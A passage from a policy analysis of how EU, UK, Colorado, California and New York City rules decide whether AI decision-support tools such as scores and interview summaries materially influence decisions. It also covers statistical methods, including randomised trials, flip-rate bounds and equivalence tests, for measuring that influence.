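- **It must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low.

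The CJEU concluded that the score is itself a decision when a bank draws strongly on it. An agency may then produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law validly authorised them, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

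The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. And if an employee of the lender had genuinely reviewed the refusal, the lender might not have to explain it to her either.

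### How far the SCHUFA reasoning extends

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sells it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not when the buyer treats it as one consideration among many. SCHUFA would have to know how each client uses its scores to know which rules apply.

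The judgment does not specify how much a decision-maker must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, and a commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but a bank that refuses 60 is a harder case. Refusal rates can also overstate the influence of the scores, because some applicants with low scores also have low incomes and the bank might have refused them anyway.

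The judges' reasoning weakens the argument that a step has little effect because someone else decides later. For example, if an employer excludes nearly everyone whose professional register check returns "not confirmed", the employer treats that result much as the banks treated a low score. The ruling does not decide how to read the AI Act's exemption, which belongs to a different law, and SCHUFA's scoring could not use that exemption anyway because it is profiling.

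It is still uncertain whether Article 22 would apply to the register check. The CJEU ruled on a score that evaluated a person and closely tracked the outcome, while the check only compares a number with a register. A translation or a document index has less in common with that score than the check does, because even a serious error in it rarely determines the outcome.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Job centre advisers had the final say on the group, but the court held that this was not enough to rule out an automated decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the advisers relied on the result. This is a sensible way to apply the judgment, because an adviser may have the formal power to disagree with the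 system but rarely use it.

The CJEU returned to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

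The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a package separate from the amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal does not appear to have become law yet. It would make some automated decisions easier to justify but would not redefine "decision", so the central point of the SCHUFA judgment would still apply.

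### Colorado's new threshold

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision. To meet that threshold, a system's output only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it, according to another Mondaq commentary. The act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

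Under Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it is both more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

The law left the details to the state's attorney general. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it can be de minimis if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

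For example, an employer might give up to 60 points for work samples, 30 for an interview and 10 for an AI score, and hire applicants who reach 70. An applicant with 42 points for her work samples and 23 for her interview has 65, so she gets the job if her AI score is 5 but not if it is 4.

The score decides her case, so it is not trivial and would probably count under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that it was de minimis because the other criteria contributed 65 points. Since an output must pass both of the law's tests to be regulated, a factor that changed the outcome could escape regulation. Standard 2 measures a factor's average importance, which is a poor guide to its effect on borderline cases.

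Industry preferred Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, supported a stronger version of it and asked the state to recognise that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since selecting cases for scrutiny can change outcomes by itself.

### Who has to prove influence

Under the August draft, regulators would not have to prove influence in every case. The state would presume material influence if a tool produced a rank, score, recommendation or similar output about a person, the decision-maker reviewed that output or used it to screen the data she saw, and the outcome was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence.

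The reference to screening data is the part most relevant to minor tasks, because it would cover some tools that influence a decision by controlling what the decision-maker reads. But it would apply only to tools that also rank or score the person, or draw some other inference about them.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the last condition. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the state's choice of Standard 2 in its October draft but argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool.

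Crenshaw is right that agreement between a person and a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. If a recruiter and a tool each reject 80% of applicants, and their choices are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Disagreement is also weak evidence that a tool had no influence, because an official can reject its estimate and still choose a figure closer to it than they otherwise would have.

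This is a reason to make the presumption rebuttable rather than to abandon it. The employer knows what its recruiters read and can keep records, while a rejected applicant usually doesn't know what the tool produced or who looked at it.

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that Colorado adopted its rules on 19 November. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption applies when a tool produces a score or similar output about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The decision no longer seems to have to agree with the output for the presumption to apply, but the employer can use a decision that contradicts the output as one piece of evidence in its defence.

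The rules include an example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores influenced her. She can probably rebut this by documenting her review, but not if she simply hires the person at the top of the list.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. The time requirement is an improvement on laws that only require a reviewer with the power to disagree, because an employer would struggle to show that someone who spent a few seconds on each applicant had analysed the information independently.

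An applicant rejected with the help of a covered tool can ask for a human review, which the employer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and may not default to the tool's output. The adopted rules bar AI from assisting with this review. This could be a strong remedy for someone whose interview the AI misrepresented, because the reviewer would have to go back to the interview.

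None of this has been tested in practice. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

### Colorado's exclusion for summaries

Colorado treats summaries more leniently than other minor tasks. The law excludes any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, regardless of how much the tool influences the decision. A summarization tool that often leaves out decisive facts could change many outcomes, and the law would still not cover its provider or user.

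By contrast, the law requires that narrow procedural tasks neither generate an inference about a person nor materially influence a decision. This is close to the influence reading of the AI Act. But the bill also says that clerical uses never materially influence a decision, so a company could argue that its duplicate detector is clerical even if false matches cause people to lose their benefits.

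The result is backwards. If either exclusion should require evidence of low influence, it is the one for summaries, because an omission in a summary is much harder to catch than a false duplicate match.

A practical argument for Colorado's approach is that a simple exclusion spares small employers from having to study the effects of document-summarising software, which almost every office will soon use. This matters because Colorado, unlike California, does not exempt small organisations. The legislature could have kept most of this benefit by limiting the exclusion to summaries that link to their sources, or to cases in which the decision-maker also has the original document.

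### Laws that look at the human

In California, an automated tool falls under the rules only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces a decision-maker if it uses the output without human involvement. A person is involved only if she

- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
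- has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

California's test is easier to apply than Colorado's because a company can describe its procedure before it makes any decisions and does not have to estimate what would have happened without the tool. But the test depends on what the reviewer does, not on whether the tool affects her, so the radiologists who followed wrong AI ratings would probably count as fully involved.

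The UK's test is similar. Since the 2025 reform, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The reform also made it easier to fully automate decisions in many situations, as long as people can contest them and get human intervention. A tool that transcribes or files would rarely meet such a threshold, because someone still has to decide what to do with the result.

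These tests suit their purpose of protecting people from decisions made without real human involvement. They are much less suited to judging whether a minor task is harmless, because a person can be thoroughly involved in a decision that is based on an incomplete file.

### One interview summary under three laws

Suppose an employer covered by the laws of Colorado, California and New York City uses a tool to record job interviews and summarise each on one page. A manager who did not attend the interviews reads the summaries and the applicants' work samples, then decides whom to hire. The provider offers three versions of the tool.

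| Version | Colorado | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | Excluded | Depends on the manager's review | Outside the law |
| Summary with remarks such as "lacks confidence" | Probably presumed to have influence | Depends on the manager's review | Probably outside the law |
| Summary with a score that counts for 40% of the decision | Presumed to have influence | Depends on the manager's review | Inside the law if no other criterion counts as much |

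In Colorado, whether a narrow AI task counts as materially influencing a decision depends mainly on the form of the output. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, reads the August draft as excluding tools that only summarise but applying the presumption to most products that score structured interviews. A remark such as "lacks confidence" would probably bring a summary under the presumption, because the draft treated any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference.

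New York City's law applies only to tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A page of prose probably doesn't count. The score in the third version does, but the employer could avoid the law by giving the score slightly less weight than the work sample, such as 33% against 34%. The score might still influence a manager who reads it first just as much.

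California's rules do not apply to any of the three versions if the manager understands the output, studies the other relevant information and can decide freely. If she works through forty summaries in an afternoon and opens nothing else, she arguably fails the second condition. California's rules could then apply even to the plain summary, which Colorado excludes. The employer would reply that a plain summary contains no decision for her to adopt, and a regulator might well agree.

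Suppose the plain summary leaves out that an applicant managed a payroll for three years, and the manager rejects her for lack of experience. The omission changes the outcome, yet Colorado and New York City would not regulate the tool. California would, but only because of how the manager worked.

### What happened when New York employers judged themselves

Local Law 144 provides the best evidence so far on what happens when organisations judge their own tools against a threshold of influence. Employers whose tools meet the threshold must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. An employer that decides its tool falls below the threshold does not have to publish anything, including its reasons.

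For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as an ordinary job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have used one below the threshold or published their audit where the students could not find it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish these employers from those that ignored their duties. The rate of violations is impossible to calculate, partly because of the law's design.

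The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants who receive no notice may not know they have anything to complain about. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, staff misdirected three quarters of them.

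The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential because a company may have had a valid reason for believing that its tool fell below the threshold. But the difference suggests that the department had not examined the companies closely enough to find out whether they had such a reason.

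Neither investigation shows how much of the problem the threshold caused. Weak enforcement and ignorance of the law could have produced similar numbers under a clearer rule. The threshold made both problems harder to detect because it depends on how much weight an employer gives a score. Applicants cannot see that weight, and inspectors can learn it only by asking.

Colorado's presumption would help with this for tools that score or rank people, because an employer that claims its tool had no influence needs records to support the claim. But users of tools that only summarise need not record why the exclusion applies, so an investigator who found no notice on an employer's website would know no more than the students did in New York.

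## How influence on decisions can be measured

Researchers have to estimate how often a tool changes decisions, because nobody can observe how an official would have decided the same case without it. Records of how often staff follow the tool are a poor basis for this estimate, and even a large randomised trial gives only a partial one.

### Two possible decisions in every case

Suppose an asylum office uses a tool that summarises interviews. For each case, let D(1) be the decision the caseworker would make with the summary, and D(0) the decision she would make without it, working the way the office otherwise would. A grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. There are then four types of case, shown here with invented numbers:

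| Without the summary, D(0) | With the summary, D(1) | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | 34 |
| Refusal | Grant | 6 |
| Grant | Refusal | 6 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 54 |

The grant rate here is 40% both with the summary (p1) and without it (p0), so the average effect, p1 − p0, is zero. The two decisions still differ in 12% of cases, which is the flip rate, P(D(1) ≠ D(0)). Changes from denial to grant and from grant to denial offset each other in the average effect, but both count toward the flip rate.

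The summaries changed the result for twelve people in every hundred, but an office that watched only its grant rate would conclude that they made no difference. The average effect shows whether a tool makes an office more generous or stricter. The flip rate, which is the share of cases where the tool changes the result, is closer to the AI Act's concern with the outcome of decisions, because an applicant who loses a claim due to a summary gains nothing when another applicant wins one.

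### What a randomised trial reveals about the flip rate

In an ordinary randomised trial, the office supplies the summary in a random half of its cases and withholds it in the other half. This yields good estimates of p1 and p0. But the office can observe only one of D(1) and D(0) in each case, and *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains that random assignment does not solve that problem.

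The trial does set limits on the flip rate. Let q be the share of cases that end in a grant either way.

- The summary turns p1 − q of all cases into grants and p0 − q into refusals, so the flip rate is p1 + p0 − 2q.
- The share q cannot be larger than p1 or p0. Setting it to the smaller of the two gives the lowest possible flip rate, |p1 − p0|.
- The share q cannot be less than zero, or less than p1 + p0 − 1, because two sets of grants that add up to more than 100% must overlap. This gives the highest possible flip rate, which is the smaller of p1 + p0 and 2 − p1 − p0.

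If the office grants 40% of claims in both halves of the trial, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. At 80%, everyone who wins with the summary would have lost without it, and everyone who wins without it would have lost with it. That is very implausible for a summary tool, but grant rates alone can't rule it out, however many cases the trial includes.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that splitting the cases by known characteristics can narrow this range. Suppose half of the applicants come from a country whose nationals win 75% of their claims and half from one whose nationals win 5%, with or without the summary. The flip rate is then at most 50% in the first half and 10% in the second, so the overall maximum falls from 80% to 30%. Splitting can also raise the minimum. If the summary raised one country's grant rate by five points and lowered the other's by five, the average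 effect would be zero, but at least 5% of decisions would have changed.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Many offices count how often staff accept a tool's output (the agreement rate) or reject it (the override rate). These rates are easy to collect, but they do not measure what staff would have done without the tool.

Suppose a tool marks forms as complete or incomplete, and clerks accept 95% of its results. If they would have reached the tool's conclusion on 94% of the forms without it, the tool changed between 1% and 11% of their decisions. These limits are calculated as they were for grants, with "agrees with the tool" in place of "grants the claim". In another office, clerks accept only 60% of the results but would have reached the tool's conclusion on just 35% of the forms unaided. There the tool changed at least 25% of decisions, although the clerks overrode it far more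 often.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the same treatment as an AI system about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation. The baseline, when they did not see it, was 33%, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation.

Researchers often avoid this problem by asking people to decide, showing them the AI's advice, letting them decide again and counting how many switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that this two-stage method has become standard in recent studies. The method suits deviation flags well, because the official has already decided when the flag appears.

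The method does not work for summaries, because the caseworker would have to read the transcript to make a first decision, and the summary could then no longer determine what she reads. Agreement rates do not work either, because a neutral summary contains no proposed outcome to agree with. An office could instead count how often caseworkers correct summaries, but few corrections may mean that the summaries are good or that nobody checks them.

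### The Dane County trial

The best-known trial of random withholding took place in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The assessment also comes with a recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

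Court staff calculated a score in every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a score. Scoring a case is not a minor task, but an office could test a summary or a search tool in the same way.

The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The average effect was close to zero, since the judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. The picture changes when the cases are split by recommendation, using figures from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

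| What the score recommended | Cash bail, score hidden | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both groups, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. Analysing the groups separately raises the minimum flip rate from 0.4% to about 5% and leaves the maximum at about 51%. The judge agreed with the score 69.9% of the time when it was hidden and 75.5% of the time when it was visible. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably between two and ten percentage points.

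This calculation was possible only because staff had also scored the cases in which the judge saw no score. An office that tests a summary tool should likewise produce a summary for every case and hide half of them from caseworkers. It can then compare cases in which caseworkers saw a faulty summary with cases in which an equally faulty one was hidden.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), also found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not.

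Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the score's influence improved the judge's decisions. They compared the decisions with what people did after release, and found that the score did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. Nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. But because the score was randomly assigned, cases with and without it were alike on average, so the difference in their error rates could still be estimated.

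### The same score in Utah

A related trial shows that a tool's average effect depends on where people use it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges released 23.6% of people without cash bail when they had the score and 18.3% when they did not.

One likely reason for the larger average effect in Utah is that judges there were much stricter than the score. When they disagreed with it, they were nearly always the stricter of the two, so following it more often meant releasing more people. In Dane County, the score was sometimes stricter than the judge and sometimes more lenient. Utah judges may also have relied more on the score because they decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer.

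The Utah results are further evidence that agreement rates are a poor measure of influence. Judges who saw the score agreed with it in about 48% of cases in Utah and 76% in Dane County, but seeing it had raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places.

### When officials change with use

The judge in Dane County saw the score in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu argue that this could distort the result (*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, 2025). A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore a score that appears in only some cases, but would pay more attention to it if it appeared in every case.

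Suppose judges who see the score in half of their cases follow it 40% of the time when it contradicts their own view, and judges who always see it follow it 60% of the time. If the score contradicts their view in 30% of cases, always by favouring cash bail, the trial would find that the score raises the cash bail rate by 12 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3), but full adoption would raise it by 18 (0.6 × 0.3). A trial that shows only half of the warnings could also overstate the effect, because judges who see too many warnings may start to ignore them.

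Raji and Liu simulated such behaviour with the Dane County data. Letting one judge always see the score and another never see it changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and very little for another. Raji and Liu assumed this behaviour rather than observing it, so their simulation shows only that the distortion could be large. The original researchers had found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones. But their test concerned the order of the cases, and according to Raji and Liu it could not detect a reaction to the overall share of cases with a score.

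The obvious alternative is to randomise officials instead of cases, so that some always have the tool and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, add officials who start using the tool at different times and others who stop. This makes it possible to separate three effects:

- The immediate effect compares officials who have just started with those who have never had the tool.
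- The habituation effect compares long-term users with officials who have just started.
- The skilling effect compares officials who have just lost the tool with those who never had it.

The total effect of an AI tool is its immediate effect plus the effect of habituation. A caseworker may check every AI summary against the transcript in her first week but hardly any after six months, so a two-week trial could find an effect of one point when the eventual effect is five. If she makes worse decisions after losing the tool than colleagues who never had it, she has probably lost some skill at reading transcripts.

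Only 51 of the 274 earlier trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated use. Their design needs at least two officials per time period, so a trial with twelve monthly periods needs at least 24, and many more for precise results. A small office would do better to randomise its officials once and run the trial for several months.

### Giving the same file to separate panels

An office can also give closed files to groups of officials, some with AI output, such as a summary, and some without. Suppose one official from each of two groups decides each of 100 files, and the official with the summary disagrees with the one without it in 25. Some of these disagreements would occur without the summary, since unaided officials also disagree with each other. If a second unaided group disagrees with the first unaided group in 18 files, the summary accounts for roughly seven of the 25 disagreements.

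This subtraction can fail badly when a tool makes officials more consistent. Suppose half of claims are weak and half are strong, and that 30% of unaided officials would grant any given weak claim and 70% would grant any given strong one. With the tool, all officials refuse the weak claims and grant the strong ones. Two unaided officials would disagree on 42% of files, but an aided and an unaided official would disagree on only 30%. The subtraction gives minus 12 points, and the grant rate stays at 50%, although the tool has changed many decisions.

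A second aided group solves this. Aided officials never disagree with each other in this example, so disagreement within the two kinds of group averages 21%. Disagreement between the groups is 30%, and the nine-point gap shows the tool's influence. In general, if a share a of unaided officials and a share b of aided officials would grant a file, the gap is (a − b)², averaged over all files. It is zero only if the tool leaves every file's chances unchanged. But it is not the flip rate, and it makes moderate shifts look tiny, since a change from 50% to 60% adds only one point.

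Larger panels can show which files the tool affects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how many people accept an AI's advice in each case by comparing the share who disagree with it in an aided and an unaided group. If ten of twenty unaided officials disagree with the advice and only six of twenty aided officials do, about 40% of those who would have disagreed have accepted it. A summary gives no advice, but an office can compare how many officials grant a claim with and without it. If fourteen of twenty grant the claim after reading the transcript and only eight of twenty do with the summary, the office should find out what the summary left out.

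### Altering the output

Researchers can measure how much harm a particular error does by introducing it deliberately. Half of a panel might receive an accurate summary of a closed asylum file, and the other half the same summary without the sentence about the detention of the claimant's brother. If 60% of the first half and 45% of the second grant the claim, the omission changes at least 15% of decisions about that file. The mammography experiment with wrong AI ratings used a similar method.

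The result has to be multiplied by how often the error occurs. If one summary in ten omits a fact this important, the omissions would change about 1.5 decisions per hundred. People who design these tests may choose unusually dramatic errors, so the planted omissions should resemble ones the tool has actually made.

Researchers can also change how information is presented while keeping the facts the same. An office could show one group of decision-makers an applicant's two statements with every difference highlighted, and show another group the same statements unmarked. If the first group refuses more claims, the highlighting influences decisions. A test of whether the highlighting is accurate could not show this effect.

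### Comparing cases near a cut-off or offices over time

Some influence can be measured from existing records. Suppose a system scores how unusual each decision on a claim is, and sends those that score 70 or more to a reviewer. A decision that scores 69 is hardly different from one that scores 70, but only the second gets a review. If 31% of claims just below the cut-off end in refusal, compared with 38% just above it, the flag has probably raised refusals by seven percentage points. Albright made the same kind of comparison at the boundary between moderate and high risk in Kentucky.

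The comparison is reliable only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody manipulates cases to move them across it. The Polish job centre clerks who chose different answers to get a different result would have made it unreliable. The comparison also provides little information about cases far from the cut-off, and it cannot be used for a transcription tool, which treats every interview alike.

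If an office already uses a tool in all cases, researchers can compare how its decisions changed after the tool was introduced with how decisions changed over the same period in an office that did not adopt it. Suppose the grant rate rises from 42% to 47% in the first office and from 41% to 44% in the second. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the tool raised the first office's grant rate by two percentage points.

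That assumption often fails because offices tend to introduce new software together with other reforms. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county had used another risk tool before and also changed related policies, so the increase does not show the effect of the score alone. A ministry with many offices could get a much better answer by randomly choosing which ones adopt a tool first.

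### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose a provider tests its tool on fifty cases and finds no statistically significant effect. The tool may still have a large effect, because a test with so few cases could easily miss it.

Professional researchers also mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no effect. In the final Dane County data, 28% of people committed a new offence in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it. Danser and colleagues conclude from this non-significant difference that the score had "no effect" on new crime. The data support only the weaker conclusion that the trial found no clear evidence of an effect.

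Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst first chooses a margin, such as two percentage points, and assumes that the tool shifts decisions by more than that. This assumption is rejected only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the average effect lies within the margin. For cash bail in the interim Dane County data, the interval runs from about −2.9 to +3.7 points, so the trial rules out an average shift of more than five points but not one of more than two.

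The number of cases needed in each arm of a trial is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ m²,

where p is the approval rate and m the margin. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The value 1.282 gives the trial an 80% chance of success (its power) if the tool truly has no average effect. At an approval rate of 40%, the formula gives:

| Average shift to rule out | Cases per arm |
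|---|---|
| More than 5 points | About 1,650 |
| More than 2 points | About 10,300 |
| More than 1 point | About 41,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A small real effect also raises that number sharply. If the tool shifts approvals by one percentage point, showing that the shift is below two points takes almost 30,000 cases per arm, while the British summary pilot logged 429 cases in total.

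Passing an equivalence test shows only that a tool's average effect is small. A tool could pass with a two-point margin even if it turned many grants into refusals and equally many refusals into grants. An office that wants to rule this out also needs panels or a test with altered outputs.

### Subgroups and differences between officials

A tool may affect some groups more than others, or affect them in opposite directions. In the interim Dane County data, 16.2% of women received cash bail when the score was shown, compared with 20.9% when it was not. For men, the share was 28.2% with the score and 26.4% without it. But the data include only 400 women, so allowing for chance, the true effect on them could range from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of three.

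An office with applicants from eight language groups would need about 26,400 cases to test each group for a five-point shift. Even if the tool had no effect on any group and each test had an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all eight succeed would be 17% (0.8⁸), so the office would need more cases to be confident of the result.

Searching many groups for significant differences can produce false alarms. If a tool has no effect and researchers test twenty groups at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers should therefore name the groups they care about before they see the data, starting with those for whom the tool is most likely to fail, such as speakers of languages it transcribes badly.

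Trials that randomise officials also need more cases, because decisions by the same person resemble each other. Fifty decisions by one strict official provide less information about the tool than fifty decisions by fifty people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of cases per official and r measures how similar one official's decisions are. With 50 cases per official and r = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and ruling out a five-point shift takes about 5,700 cases in each arm, decided by 114 officials.

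Randomising by case avoids most of this problem, because each official works both with and without the tool, so differences in strictness between officials cancel out. A trial by case therefore suits tools that are unlikely to change how officials work in general, such as a duplicate detector. For a summary tool, whose main danger is that caseworkers gradually stop reading transcripts, a trial by official is worth the extra difficulty.

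### Behaviour during a trial

Caseworkers who know researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual. This would make a summary tool look less influential than it will be after the trial. Panels are particularly prone to this problem because their members know they are in a test and usually have fewer other cases waiting.

Caseworkers will know whether they have a summary, but an office can make the trial less noticeable by using the ordinary case system, collecting results from routine records and running the trial long enough for caseworkers to return to their usual habits. The system can also log how often caseworkers open the full transcript. If they open it in 80% of cases during the trial but only 30% a few months later, the office should not rely on the trial's result.

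### Testing on live cases

Randomly withholding a tool means that two people with identical claims may go through different procedures. This is defensible when nobody knows whether the tool helps, because neither applicant is clearly worse off. Offices also already treat similar people differently when they try out software with some caseworkers first. An outside ethics board should still review the plan, as Harvard University's did for the Dane County trial.

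It is harder to justify withholding a tool that probably catches mistakes, such as one that finds contradictions in a finished decision. Instead, the office can record the official's decision before showing her the tool's output, then let her reconsider before she informs the applicant. Every case still gets the check, and the office can count how many decisions change.

Closed files are suitable for tests that plant errors, as long as the officials have not seen them before. Planting errors in live cases is not acceptable, because someone could lose a justified claim. If a panel's decisions suggest that the original decision was wrong, the office should have a way to reopen the case.

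Applicants should know that a trial is taking place, but telling them which group they are in could affect the result, since a person who knows that the caseworker has a summary may send extra documents. The office could give each applicant the details after the decision, in time for an appeal.

Trials also take longer than most managers want to wait. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would supply the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report came out four years later. To avoid adopting a tool before it knows the results, an office could set a date for an interim analysis and decide beforehand which findings would lead it to expand, change or stop using the tool.

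## How a regulator could test a claim of no material influence

Regulators can check most claims to the exemption by reading the provider's documents, looking at real outputs and finding out how staff use the tool. This takes fewer resources than a randomised trial, which regulators cannot run for every tool whose provider claims the exemption. EU authorities already have some of the powers they would need.

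### What authorities can do now

A provider does not need an authority's approval to claim the exemption, but according to the European Commission, it must be able to produce its written assessment whenever an authority asks.

According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempt system is high-risk must evaluate its classification. If the evaluation confirms that the system is high-risk, the authority must order the provider to bring it into compliance. The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time seems to escape a fine for the misclassification.

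The authority must base its evaluation on the conditions in Article 6(3) and on the Commission's guidelines, which gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests. A contested evaluation could therefore quickly raise the unsettled question of whether influence is a separate test.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the European Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, the supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a provider sells a summary tool to an asylum office, the AI Office can inspect the provider's premises, demand access to the tool and order the provider to keep its data. A national authority still supervises the asylum office, so the AI Office would need that authority's help to get the asylum office's records.

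Article 80 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page. But the classification rules enforced under it don't start until December 2027, so authorities will probably have little to enforce before then.

### The register after the 2026 amendment

The Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register exempt systems. Nine civil-society organisations opposed this in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper coordinated by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. They argued that without a register, even the authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves, and therefore whose assessments to request.

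In the European Union's amending regulation, Parliament and the Council kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To reduce costs, they deleted two items from each entry: the list of countries where the system is available and, as Statewatch's *Annex II* page shows, a "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the entry still gives the provider's details, the tool's name, purpose and market status, and the condition the provider relies on.

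EDRi objects that the cuts make it harder for outsiders to check whether companies classify their systems correctly. The cuts affect authorities less, because they can still request the full assessment. But an official in Portugal can no longer tell from the register which tools are available in the country.

The public cannot see the entries for asylum tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, entries for law enforcement, migration and asylum go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries also omit the condition on which the provider relies. An asylum office that wants to look up a tool before buying it, as the Commission advises, may therefore have to ask the provider. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also request the documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them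 for their work.

### The evidence arises after the sale

A provider cannot know before the sale whether caseworkers will have ten minutes or an hour for each transcript. The office using the tool knows this, but the AI Act does not require it to keep logs for an exempt tool or share them with the provider.

Article 80 also directs the authority's orders at the software provider. If caseworkers rely on summaries because their managers have doubled the caseload, an order to the provider will not give them more time to read.

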